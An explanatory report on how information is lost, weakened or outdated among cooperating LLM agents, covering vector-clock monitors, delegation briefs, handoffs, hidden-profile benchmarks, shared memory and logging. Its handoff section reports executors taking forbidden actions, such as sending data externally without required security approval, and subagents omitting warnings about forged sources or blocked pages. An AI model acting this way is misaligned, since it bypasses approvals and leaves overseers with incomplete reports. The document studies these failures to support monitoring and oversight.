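A team's software can track which messages could have influenced which decisions. One event could have influenced another if it came earlier in the same agent's history, if the first event was sending a message and the second was receiving it, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Fagin and colleagues prove that in a system with unlimited delays, this relation contains everything the agents could work out about the order of events, even by combining all their knowledge.

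A vector clock records the relation with a list of counters, one for each agent. An agent adds one to its own counter at every event and attaches the whole list to every message it sends. On receiving a message, it takes the larger of the two values for each counter and then adds one to its own. In the release example, with A's counter first:

| Event | Clock |
|---|---|
| A sends "the release is on hold" | (1, 0) |
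| B receives the message | (1, 1) |
| B publishes the release | (1, 2) |

An event could have influenced another if none of its counters is larger than the other event's matching counter. A's message, at (1, 0), could therefore have influenced B's decision to publish, at (1, 2). If A had then done something else at (2, 0), that event and the publication could not have influenced each other, because the first counter is larger in A's event and the second is larger in B's.

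Now suppose that B's harness removes the hold message from the context between the second and third events. The clock at publication still reads (1, 2), or (1, 3) if the system counts the compaction as an event. A's entry is 1 in either case, because entries in a vector clock never decrease. That entry shows that the message reached B before B published, but not that it was still in B's context by then.

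*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) uses vector clocks to control what agents may do. A developer writes conditions on the events that could have influenced a decision, and a monitoring program checks those conditions while the agents work. In Bollig's example, one agent runs tests, another looks for security flaws, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge a change into the code. The Committer may merge only if the latest reports visible to it concern this version of the change and show that it passed both checks, with no later failure visible.

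Suppose the tests pass, a further test then fails, and the report of the failure hasn't reached the Committer when it decides. The condition holds and the Committer merges the change. A log sorted by the time of sending would place the failure before the merge, which could wrongly make the Committer look careless. Bollig proves that the monitor always reaches the correct result for the events visible to the agent, and has checked the core of the proof by computer. For the code review, the monitor takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and adds 1.2 kilobytes to each message.

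"Visible" here means that a chain of messages has reached the agent. The monitor keeps its own copies of the values it needs, and Bollig leaves what the agent itself retains up to the implementation. The Committer's monitor can therefore correctly report that a test result is visible even when the result is no longer in the context of the Committer's model.

This separation could let B's developer enforce a hold even after compaction has removed every trace of it from B's context. The developer could allow publication only if the latest visible value of A's variable "hold" is "false". Once B had received the message, its monitor would store "true" and block publication.

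The wording of the condition matters because the logic treats any comparison with a missing value as false. If B has received nothing from A, the condition "hold = false" fails and the release stays blocked, whereas "not (hold = true)" would allow it. Someone also has to define the variable in advance, and the monitor can't account for a hold message that is still on its way.

### Having information without using it

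Under the formal definition, an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including consequences too hard for it to derive. Halpern and Moses accept this for their purposes but note that other definitions take an agent's computing power into account.

A language model may also ignore a plainly stated fact, just as models sometimes ignored standing instructions that were still in their context. So even if B's context includes the hold message, A can't conclude that B will act on it.

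The formal result does show that if agent B's context would be exactly the same with and without a hold on publication, the hold can't affect how likely B is to publish.

### Forgetting on purpose

Forgetting can also help agents reach agreements. Schlegel and Sun consider a paradox that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in the sale of secret information. Buyers want to inspect the information before paying, but once they have seen it, they have no need to pay. The seller therefore refuses to show it, and a sale that would have benefited both sides may never happen.

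A seller could let a buyer inspect information before paying if the buyer could prove it would forget the information unless it paid. Schlegel and Sun model this as a pill that erases chosen memories, and suggest that AI agents could do something similar in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that hides its data from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The buyer's agent would examine the secret there, then either pay or lose the data. They argue that provable forgetting could also shorten negotiations, because a party that forgets past offers can't hold out to build a reputation for toughness.

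The proof is essential because a program could easily keep a hidden copy. Ordinary compaction wouldn't satisfy a seller, because the full transcript often remains on disk. Trusted hardware isn't completely secure either. Researchers have shown that attackers can recover data from its timing and memory use.

In Schlegel and Sun's model, a player who takes the pill remembers taking it, and the other players observe that they took it. A usually gets no such signal when B's harness compacts B's context. If the harness notified A of each compaction and kept B from publishing until A replied, A could resend the hold before B acted.

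## What is lost when one agent passes its work to another?

An orchestrator delegates a task by writing a brief, and the subagent has only that brief and whatever it can find with its own tools. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, a Claude Code subagent starts a fresh conversation unless it is a fork, which inherits the orchestrator's history. Either way, its tool calls and their results stay in its own context, and only its final message goes back to the orchestrator. Information can therefore be lost both when the orchestrator writes the brief and when the subagent writes its final message.

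The same boundary exists when one agent stops partway through a task and another takes over. In both cases, a handoff can fail by leaving out a fact or by stating it in a way that no longer restricts what the next agent does. A handoff that called the hold on a software release a formality would fail in the second way.

### What briefs leave out and what they add

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked models to build working AI agents for simulated businesses. In the researchers' own harness, an orchestrator interviews the customer, and a coding subagent writes the program after receiving only what the orchestrator types into two text fields. The finished program has to read its input from fields with exact names, so the researchers could check the orchestrator's instructions for those names and count how often they were missing.

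In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 per cent), the orchestrator had a necessary field name and never passed it on to the subagent. All 29 cases came from the 126 builds whose programs had to read attached files. In one case, the program had to review a contract that arrived in a field called "file_data", but the orchestrator told the subagent that the text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent guessed three other names, and the finished program never read the contract.

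Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 lost no field names in 18 such builds each, while GPT-OSS-120B lost them in 8 of 18. On the compliance-review task, where most of the losses occurred, builds that lost field names scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. Some of that gap is probably because weaker models lost the names more often and would have scored lower anyway. The count also covers only field names. An orchestrator can just as easily omit a business rule or a customer's answer, which is much harder to detect.

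A brief can also contain too much. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked models to look up facts such as the publication years of books. Either a single agent searched the web itself, or an orchestrator without a search tool sent each question to a subagent running the same model. The orchestrators often added details to the question. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93 per cent of the time for older books but only 6 per cent of the time for books published after its training data ended. For example, when the user asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of a song with that title. The subagent answered 2015, which was correct for the song.

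A single agent can make the same wrong guess in a search query, but it still has the original question in its context when the results arrive, whereas the subagent had only the question about the song.

### What reports leave out

In the same experiments, websites often blocked the agents from opening a page. Single agents still answered 73 per cent of the affected questions correctly, compared with 52 to 54 per cent when an orchestrator delegated them to subagents. A single agent sees that a page is blocked and can try another source. In one delegated run, a subagent couldn't open a World Bank page and didn't mention this in its report, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

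The two groups of questions weren't identical, because page visits failed more often when agents delegated. A single agent could also spend more of its search allowance on a difficult question, while each subagent had a small, fixed one. But asking subagents to report inaccessible pages didn't solve the problem. With that instruction, GPT-5's accuracy when delegating rose from 35 to 44 per cent on questions about recent economic growth, still far below the 89 per cent it reached alone, and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 73 to 64 per cent.

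An answer without supporting evidence is also hard for the orchestrator to judge. One subagent correctly reported that a novel was published in 2016, but the orchestrator had the year as 2022 and rejected the answer. Stojanovska and colleagues suggest that seeing an answer's sources could help an orchestrator decide whether to trust it, but reports often omit them.

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) measured how often agents' reports omit a sign that a source is unreliable. They gave agents 180 questions about invented facts and a store of 35 files. Five were forgeries that lacked the catalogue line found in every genuine record. When Claude Opus 5 read the files itself, it noted the missing provenance in all 180 runs and gave the forged answer once. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 read them and reported back to Opus 5, only 96 of its 180 reports included that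 warning, and Opus 5 gave the forged answer 75 times.

Delegation alone didn't cause these errors. Delegated runs never produced the wrong answer when the store contained no forgeries, and they never gave the forged answer when Opus 5 was the subagent. The missing warnings explain only part of the result, because Opus 5 still gave the forged answer in 21 of the 96 runs where the report included the warning. With a different kind of forgery, reports without the warning did not clearly increase errors.

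This control doesn't show that delegation between equally capable models is harmless. Stojanovska and colleagues used the same model as orchestrator and subagent, and accuracy on recent facts still fell. The orchestrators had to write briefs about things they had no information on, and a careful subagent can't fully make up for a misleading brief.

### When a requirement becomes a remark

In the cases so far, the receiving agent lacked some information. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied handoffs that may keep the information but weaken its effect. In one task, an agent has to send a summary of a vendor's security controls outside the company before a deadline, but the security review hasn't approved it.

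Each episode has three stages. A reviewer with the full policy record identifies the blocker, the unresolved condition that forbids an action. A handoff writer turns the review into a summary, plan or note. An executor then chooses from a fixed list of actions. It receives the handoff and the goal but not the policy record. The researchers describe a blocker in four parts:

z = (s, q, o, f)

Here s is the stop status, q is the unmet prerequisite, o is the authority that can resolve it, and f is the fallback action the agent may take in the meantime. In the vendor task, s is "do not send", q is the missing approval, o is whoever can grant it, and f is requesting that approval.

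The main experiment has 1,296 episodes across six model configurations. The reviewer correctly identified the blocker in every episode, and the permissions never changed, so the researchers could compare different handoffs of the same finding. They count a blocker as deactivated when the handoff weakens it to a caveat, defers it, or omits parts the executor needs to act on it.

| How the handoff treats the blocker | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
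|---|---|---|
| Passes it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Leaves responsibility for approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compresses it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compresses it but keeps the required fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fits it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Cites a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

In the vendor example, the handoff still mentions the approval but calls it a formality to complete later. The executor acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

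Compression over several steps deactivated more blockers than deferring responsibility did, but it led to about half as many forbidden actions. The compressed handoffs often no longer included the stop status or the responsible authority. An executor with so little information may be more likely to choose the fallback, whereas a handoff that leaves approval for later gives it a reason to proceed.

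These rates don't measure how often ordinary teams break rules. The researchers chose conditions that put pressure on the blocker, and they told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let caveats stop it. They also simulated the repeated compression by having a model produce the whole sequence in one response. Results also varied widely between models. Deactivation ranged from 16 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B to 70 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning, and GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action.

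The scoring relied partly on the handoff writer's own labels, which is a weakness. But when five other models judged 240 of the handoffs without seeing those labels, their majority verdict on whether the blocker still restricted action matched the original scoring about 93 per cent of the time.

### Repairing the handoff or checking the action

Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each through two executors, first unchanged and then with various repairs.

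| Change | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four parts restored | 99.2% | 0% |
| All parts except the stop status restored | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Same handoff, but the executor must check for authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |

The full repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the fallback, so the executor received new advice as well as the missing information. A separate test restored one part at a time. Without any repair, executors chose the forbidden action in 81.2 per cent of cases. Restoring the stop status alone brought this to zero, but restoring the prerequisite alone only reduced it to 73.4 per cent, even though every handoff in that group included a description of what was missing.

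The authorisation check did not change the handoffs, and 95.3 per cent of them still failed to present the blocker as binding. The check worked because the executor had to look for permission itself instead of relying on the handoff's description. This makes it a valuable safeguard for that one action, but another agent that later reads the same handoff without performing the check will probably make the original mistake. A test of the final action alone would not reveal this problem, because the outcome is almost the same as with a repaired handoff.

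### Facts that travel without their limits

Limits on who may see a piece of information are also easy to lose. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on handing over facts together with such limits, for example that only the scheduling agent should know about a private appointment. When handoffs could be no longer than 25 words, three models dropped between 25 and 39 per cent of the limits entirely but none of the facts the next agent needed for its task.

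Even if a limit on disclosure survives the handoff, it may be too vague to work. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini the same private information with differently worded limits and asked it to write for an audience that shouldn't see it. It disclosed the information in 44 of 48 tests with no limit, 35 when told to "use discretion", 6 when asked to consider not disclosing it, and 2 when told it was confidential. Finding the words "use discretion" in a handoff log is therefore weak evidence that the receiving agent had a usable rule.

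A field listing the permitted audiences for each fact cut disclosure to zero for GPT-5-mini. This is a best case, because the researchers derived the lists from their own annotations of the scenarios. When they reversed the entries, the model disclosed the information in 44 of 48 tests, so the field helps only if it is correct. An agent filling it in from a long conversation would sometimes make mistakes, and errors in 5 per cent of the labels led to 2 disclosures in 48 tests.

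Passing information through more agents can hide the loss. In a three-step chain where each agent recalled only part of the previous handoff, the limits steadily weakened, but later agents sometimes disclosed less because they had also lost the private fact.

### When separate contexts are worth the loss

Delegation saves space in the orchestrator's context and lets several subagents work in parallel. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends it for side tasks that produce logs, search results or file contents the orchestrator won't need again. Delegation is now standard, and *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the harnesses that support it.

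A fresh context can also protect a subagent from the orchestrator's mistakes. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu, 2026) examines subagents that inherit the full history, including conclusions the orchestrator has since abandoned. A subagent may act on such a conclusion even when the evidence it has contains the right answer, and some smaller models did worse with the inherited history than without it.

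These benefits don't always outweigh the losses. Stojanovska and colleagues compared single agents with orchestrators that had to delegate, using four models and four datasets. On average, both answered 77 per cent of questions about older facts correctly, but on recent facts the single agents scored 75 per cent and the orchestrators 66 per cent. Each request covered at most five items, so a single agent's context had little chance to overflow. Separate contexts might help more on longer tasks.

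How well delegation works also depends on the models' ability. In *The Harness Effect* (2026), a study of agent software for businesses, the two strongest models scored about 0.85 on delegation, and the fastest, cheapest ones scored between 0.42 and 0.45. Using a cheap model to read a lot of material saves the most money, but Wang and Mannby's results suggest this also runs the greatest risk of losing a warning. Delegation makes most sense when the subagent has to read a lot, the result is short enough to state in full, and someone can check it.

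### Transcripts, structured briefs and the original record

A successor can receive the full transcript, a structured record with fixed fields, or a short message with access to the original material. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats on 739 unfinished tasks, such as customer orders that an earlier agent had partly processed. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 met every requirement of a task. The first three formats had the same length limit.

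| What the successor received | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| Most recent part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured record | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, supplied by the researchers | 85.3% |

Of the formats given to all six models tested, the full history worked best for every model. Even then, GPT-5.4 failed to meet at least one requirement in 42 per cent of tasks, because it still had to work out which decisions were current and which steps were complete. Passing on the full transcript would also fill the orchestrator's context with everything the subagent had read, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating.

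An agent with more context doesn't always behave better. In tests by Wang, Goyal and colleagues, GPT-5-mini disclosed private information in 20 of 48 cases when it worked alone from the original conversation, which still contained every limit. It did so in only 2 of 48 cases when it received a handoff that stated the limit explicitly.

The advantage of the structured record is less certain than the table suggests. When Li and colleagues also required the reported order status to match, five of the six models did worse with the structured record than with the recent transcript, although most of these differences could be due to chance. The successor also repeated an address update in 2 of the 114 runs where the structured record clearly showed that the update was complete.

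Fixed fields in a handoff make omissions easier to notice. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises that every brief state the exact question, the sources and tools the subagent may use, the answer's format, the success criteria, and when to stop and report uncertainty. *LCM* (2026), a design for managing an agent's context, requires the orchestrator to state what work it is delegating and what it is keeping. For any unresolved blocker, a handoff could add the four parts that Sun and colleagues identified. However, fixed fields can't cover every detail that will matter, and a wrong entry can be as harmful as a missing one.

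An agent with access to the original record can find details that nobody thought to include in the handoff. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give their coding subagent the interface specification as a file, so it no longer depends on the orchestrator's paraphrase. A similar approach can work for the subagent's reports. In *The Harness Effect*, the subagent returns a short summary and the harness carries the citations separately, which keeps the sources available without putting all of them in the orchestrator's context. Access to earlier records also recovered much of the loss in Liu's chains of players.

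Wang and Mannby tested the value of the original record most directly. In a simulated chain, they gave five models a report from an agent that had been misled. The models answered wrongly in about 96 per cent of 780 trials when they had only the report, and in none when they also had the source record.

In that test, the record was already in the context. Otherwise, the agent has to open it, and agents often ignore files that a harness has saved for them. But when Wang and Mannby told an orchestrator in a real coding harness to read the record itself, it gave the forged answer in none of 40 runs, compared with 15 of 40 when it relied on its subagent. Reading every record would cancel the savings from delegation, but an orchestrator could read only the few that determine whether it may take an irreversible action.

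## Can agents with different partial views pool what they know?

An agent can use a brief or a report to pass information to another agent that needs it. But in a joint decision, each agent may have part of the evidence without knowing which parts the others lack, so the team can make the wrong decision even when its members together have all the evidence they need.

### Hidden profiles

Psychologists study this problem with a task called a hidden profile. Suppose three agents have to choose between options A and B. Four facts favour A, seven favour B, and all eleven are equally convincing. Every agent has all the facts for A, but six of the seven facts for B each appear in only one agent's context.

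| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a1, a2, a3, a4 | b1, b2, b3 | A |
| Agent 2 | a1, a2, a3, a4 | b1, b4, b5 | A |
| Agent 3 | a1, a2, a3, a4 | b1, b6, b7 | A |
| All three together | 4 facts | 7 facts | B |

All three agents start out preferring A, by four facts to three. If they shared everything, B would win by seven to four.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) tested whether students pool what they know when making a group decision. Groups of four chose among three invented candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight positive attributes and the others had four each, but in some groups each member read about only two of the best candidate's eight. Those groups tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion.

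Their explanation is partly that a fact everyone has gets more chances to come up. If each of three members independently mentions any fact they have with probability 0.3, a shared fact comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one member has. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which in the table is A.

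In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) found that groups of three talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents must choose a destination in an emergency. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill.

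Each agent also has one private fact: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, or a massive fire blocks the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, still reachable by road. But an agent that knows the height of the river and doesn't know about the dam has little reason to rule out the bridge.

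Across 15 models, groups of agents that each held only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67 per cent in groups and 98 per cent with all the facts. People had the same difficulty on three of the tasks, where human groups scored 38.5 per cent after discussion and people who had all the facts scored 60.4 per cent.

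In every task the shared facts point to the wrong answer, so the 30 per cent does not show how well agents do in ordinary teamwork. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to generate most of the tasks, and kept only those it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved with only some of them. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Li and colleagues changed the discussion in 18 of the tasks to find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to reason from them. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

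| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 4% | 17% |
| Free discussion, with an extra agent summarising each round | 24% | 71% |
| Two-stage protocol | 80% | 73% |
| All of an agent's facts added to its first message | 93% | 98% |

The agents could clearly reason from the facts once they had them. In a separate test on three tasks, telling agents to share everything raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 47 per cent, still well below the 73 per cent it reached with complete information.

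Agents can put every fact in the first message when each has only a few. An agent that has read thousands of lines of logs would fill its teammates' contexts this way, so it has to select facts without knowing what the others need. The two-stage protocol requires some selection. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. The agents then summarise the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before they vote. Selection is still fairly easy here when an agent has just one private fact to find.

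Other changes had mixed effects. Telling one of four agents to argue against the rest raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 49 per cent but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89 to 31. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than 1 point in groups of seven. The comparison between group sizes is weak because the tasks differed, and most sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks.

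### Choosing what the discussion needs next

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, replace the fixed speaking order with a controller, a program that chooses the next step after each message. Every agent first reports how probable it considers each option. The controller averages these reports and scores the state of the discussion:

J = α₁H + α₂D + α₃R − α₄G + α₅C + α₆P

H is the group's uncertainty and D is the disagreement between agents. R measures how much the last message repeated, G measures how much new evidence it added, and C measures the length of the transcript. P penalises premature consensus, and applies when the group is more than 70 per cent confident early on and the last message added little evidence. The weights α₁ to α₆ are fixed in advance, and a lower J is better.

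The controller then chooses one of these actions:

| Action | What happens | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | An agent looks for flaws in the leading answer | The agent furthest from the average view |
| Clarify | An agent explains why it disagrees | The agent furthest from the average view |
| Seek evidence | An agent gives one relevant fact it hasn't shared | The agent that has spoken least |
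| Route | An agent gives brief facts that separate the options | The agent that has spoken least |
| Vote | The discussion ends | Everyone votes |

The simplest controller follows fixed rules, such as issuing a challenge when confidence is high but recent evidence is weak. Other versions use a small neural network or a language model to choose the action, and only some can call a vote early.

With the fixed rules, 12 models averaged 83 per cent on HiddenBench, compared with 26 per cent when agents simply took turns. Agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them averaged 70 per cent. Most of the advantage over complete information came from small models. Qwen3-1.7B scored 27 per cent with complete information and 64 per cent with the controller, while the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 95 to 100 per cent.

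The comparison with turn-taking probably makes the controller look better than it should. Babu and colleagues didn't compare the controller with the two-stage protocol, which also produced large gains, so it is unclear how much is gained by choosing each step instead of following a simple routine for sharing facts. When they removed one action at a time, accuracy fell most without "route", so much of the benefit may come from getting quiet agents to speak.

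Consilience also includes a statistical check, which tries all the available actions on copies of the discussion before the system commits to one. The regret of an action is how much lower J would have been after the best alternative. The system uses earlier discussions to calculate a threshold that a proposed action's regret should stay below with a chosen probability, and it replaces any proposal that exceeds the threshold. The guarantee applies to J in each round separately and doesn't ensure a correct answer. On the same 12 models, the fixed rules averaged 82 per cent without this check, so the check adds little accuracy for the extra messages it requires.

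On a second set of tasks, about planning group travel, agents with all the facts were right 37 per cent of the time. Agents that took turns reached 50 per cent, and the best version of Consilience reached 67 per cent. Having every fact in the context wasn't enough in these tasks, and discussion seems to have helped the agents use those facts.

### Memory and message design

HiddenBench gives agents their facts at the start. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also tests teams that must track a negotiation or explore their surroundings. The table shows scores for Qwen-Plus, the strongest model tested, and lists the designs in the same order as their scores.

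| Task | What each agent sees | Designs | Scores out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question (2 agents) | Part of the evidence | Free dialogue; labelled messages | 56; 59 |
| Schedule a meeting (5 agents) | Its own calendar and the group chat | Free negotiation; memory; memory and fixed phases | 14; 40; 64 |
| Collect resources on a grid (4 to 8 agents) | Nearby squares and messages sent to it | No memory or messages; memory; memory and messages to random teammates; memory and messages to chosen teammates; the same with structured messages | 39; 53; 53; 60; 62 |

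In the first task, labels mark each message as a request, a piece of evidence or a final answer. The labels raised scores by 1 to 7 points, depending on the model, and shortened the messages by 45 to 73 per cent.

In the scheduling task, the memory records each agent's free times and the slots that the group has proposed or rejected. This memory raised the success rate by between 1 and 26.5 percentage points. Adding fixed phases, in which agents search broadly, propose slots and then vote, raised it by another 23.5 to 40 points. GPT-5-nano gained almost nothing from memory alone, but its success rate rose from 2 to 42 per cent when the phases were added.

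In the grid game, memory improved scores by 2 to 32 points. Messages to random teammates changed them by only −0.2 to +4.1 points. Scores rose by another 2 to 7 points when each agent first decided whether a message was necessary and who should receive it. These agents also sent about a third less text, although for two of the four models the tokens used to make that decision cancelled out the reduction.

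The grid game is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which several agents work for a common reward and each acts only on its own observations. In 2002, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best joint plan is NEXP-hard, even for two agents whose observations together reveal the full state. No algorithm can therefore solve all such problems in time that grows polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists believe that the worst cases take more than exponential time. A single agent can plan from its own belief about the state, but an agent on a team must also allow for what its teammates will do after anything they might have observed. In the proof, two agents each learn one location on a huge grid and have to name a tile for it. To be sure that neighbouring tiles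 will match, they must have agreed on a pattern for the whole grid beforehand. The result concerns exact solutions to the hardest cases, so it doesn't explain why agents fail at small tasks like those in HiddenBench. It also doesn't apply if agents can share every observation instantly and without penalty, because they can then plan as one agent.

### Does shared memory solve the problem?

A store that every agent can read and write comes close to pooling what they know, but an agent that doesn't think a fact is worth mentioning may not think it worth saving either. If the harness saves everything automatically, the other agents still have to search for the fact.

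A record of who knows what can help a team find the knowledge it needs. Psychologists call this transactive memory. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called LLMA-Mem that includes a version of it. Each agent has a profile that lists its specialisms, its estimated skill at different types of task, its past collaborations and its success rate. The system uses these profiles to divide up work. It can also keep each agent's past experiences private while the whole team shares the profiles and any reusable methods.

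LLMA-Mem improved long-term performance on coding, research and database tasks, though this result is for the whole system, not the profiles alone. A profile can identify the best agent for a security review, but it doesn't show that this agent found a flaw an hour ago. Solving the emergency task would require a record entry such as "agent 2 has information about the dam", and even that would show only that agent 2 once had the information.

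Stored entries also go out of date. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of persistent memory covering 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that an old entry can override a fresh observation because nothing marks the entry as expired. They find that researchers have focused more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it.

Two agents that write to a shared store at the same time can erase each other's work. Suppose a shared list of reasons to delay a release is empty, and a testing agent and a security agent both read it. The testing agent adds a failed test and saves the list. The security agent then adds a flaw to its own copy, which is still empty, and its save overwrites the failed test, even though both agents reported what they found. Databases commonly prevent this by rejecting changes based on an outdated version, so the security agent would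 have to reread the list before saving. A store can also let agents add entries but not replace them, which keeps both reports but leaves readers to resolve any contradictions.

If entries don't name their sources, one mistaken report repeated by three agents can look like three independent confirmations. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, cite an experiment in which Qwen3-235B answered a set of questions correctly, took part in a misleading group discussion and consolidated its memory. It then got 57 per cent of those questions wrong. A recorded source lets a reader trace repeated claims back to a single report, but it doesn't show that the report was true.

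Some information shouldn't be in a store that everyone can read. Ding and colleagues note that private memories can leak between users if the software doesn't enforce access limits. But hiding entries gives agents different partial views again, and an agent whose search returns nothing may not be able to tell whether the entry is missing or restricted. Agents can sometimes share an answer without sharing the data behind it. In MASBench's scheduling task, agents weren't allowed to publish their full calendars, but they could find a time by proposing slots and voting.

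### An agent that returns to a changed task

An agent's memory can also become outdated while its teammates continue working. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, an agent pauses after completing a travel plan. While it is away, the team replaces the hotel and the railway changes the departure time. The pickup still has to be arranged. The saved plan was accurate when the agent wrote it, and a search would rightly return it as relevant, but if the agent followed it now, it would send the traveller to the wrong hotel.

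Some changes identify what they replace, as when a new booking cancels the old one. Others make an entry invalid without mentioning it. For example, if the destination changes, a stored train recommendation no longer applies, even if no later message refers to the train.

TRACE is a software layer that decides which memories a returning agent may use. It takes the state the agent saved on leaving and applies every change made since. It removes entries that a later one explicitly replaced, then looks for changes that might have undermined the others and verifies each suspected case. It keeps only entries that are current, relevant to the task, accessible to the agent and linked to a source. TRACE then selects a short set of these that covers the agent's unfinished duties. If it can't cover them, it resets the agent's memory or blocks its return.

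Xiong and colleagues tested this with three models. When changes invalidated entries only implicitly, agents with TRACE scored 52 to 89 per cent, depending on the model, while the best alternative in the main comparison scored 27 to 70 per cent. When the updates specified what they replaced, TRACE had no consistent advantage, and agents that returned with an empty memory did better.

In a third test, TRACE kept 93 to 98 per cent of valid information and rejected at least 98 per cent of outdated information. An empty memory retains neither, but agents with one answered about as accurately as those with TRACE, probably because all the agents also received the current shared state. If that state is complete, an empty memory may be good enough.

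In a smaller test of implicit changes, TRACE used about 500,000 tokens per episode, 2.3 times as many as the simpler methods. CUPMem, which updates related memories whenever new information arrives, scored 81 per cent to TRACE's 59 but used four times as many tokens as TRACE.

### Unshared, unused or out of date

When a team's action contradicts a fact that one of its agents knew, that agent may never have shared the fact, the others may have received it and ignored it, or the team may have relied on an earlier report that was no longer true.

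In one MASBench run, two agents had to work out which of two writers had won more awards. The first agent's texts showed three wins for one writer and none for the other, so it named the first writer and ended the run before its partner had sent a message. The partner had evidence of four wins for the other writer. When the protocol required the first agent to begin with a question, it received this evidence and answered correctly. Better storage or a longer memory wouldn't have helped in the original run, because the partner never sent its evidence.

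In a scheduling run, the agents found a slot that suited all five, and it was in the shared memory. Four agents voted yes, but the fifth replied only with the date and time. The leader kept treating the slot as undecided, and the run ended without a meeting being scheduled. Sharing more information wouldn't have helped either. With a fixed voting phase, the same team agreed on the slot in the third round.

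An investigator can often tell a failure to share facts from a failure to use them by giving the agents all the facts and repeating the decision. GPT-4.1's accuracy on HiddenBench rose from 4 to 93 per cent in this test, so its groups had failed mainly because they didn't share what they knew. In the travel tasks, agents with all the facts were still wrong 63 per cent of the time, which suggests they had trouble using the facts.

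To find out that a fact has expired, an investigator has to compare its entry with the actual state both when one agent wrote it and when another relied on it. Repeating the decision with the same facts won't reveal the problem. An outdated entry also needs a different repair, because sharing it more widely only spreads the error.

A single mistake can combine these failures. In the grid game, an agent carrying sand reached a warehouse that a teammate had reported as having room for it. The agent's current observation showed no room, but the agent attributed the contradiction to "a sync lag", trusted the report and tried to unload, which failed. Chu and colleagues couldn't establish from the records whether the discrepancy came from an error in the agent's memory or a misread message. Either way, the agent had the correct figure in its context and relied on an older one. The researchers suggest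 that messages should show how recent their information is, and that agents should check planned actions against their current observations.

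## What must a log record to show what an agent knew?

Suppose agent B publishes a software release an hour after agent A told it that the release was on hold. An investigator wants to know whether the hold was in B's context when B's model requested the publication. If it was, the model had the instruction and didn't follow it. If it wasn't, something removed the instruction or kept it from arriving.

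The usual records don't show whether B's model received the hold message. A complete chat history includes the message either way, because a harness can keep the full history on disk while sending the model a shortened one. A list of tool calls shows that B published the release, but not what its model had received. A delivery receipt shows only that the message reached B's harness.

Saved messages can also mislead an investigator about who wrote them. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the harness inserted the model-written summary as a user message. If such a summary wrongly states that the user lifted the hold, a log that identifies authors only by message label will show the statement as the user's own.

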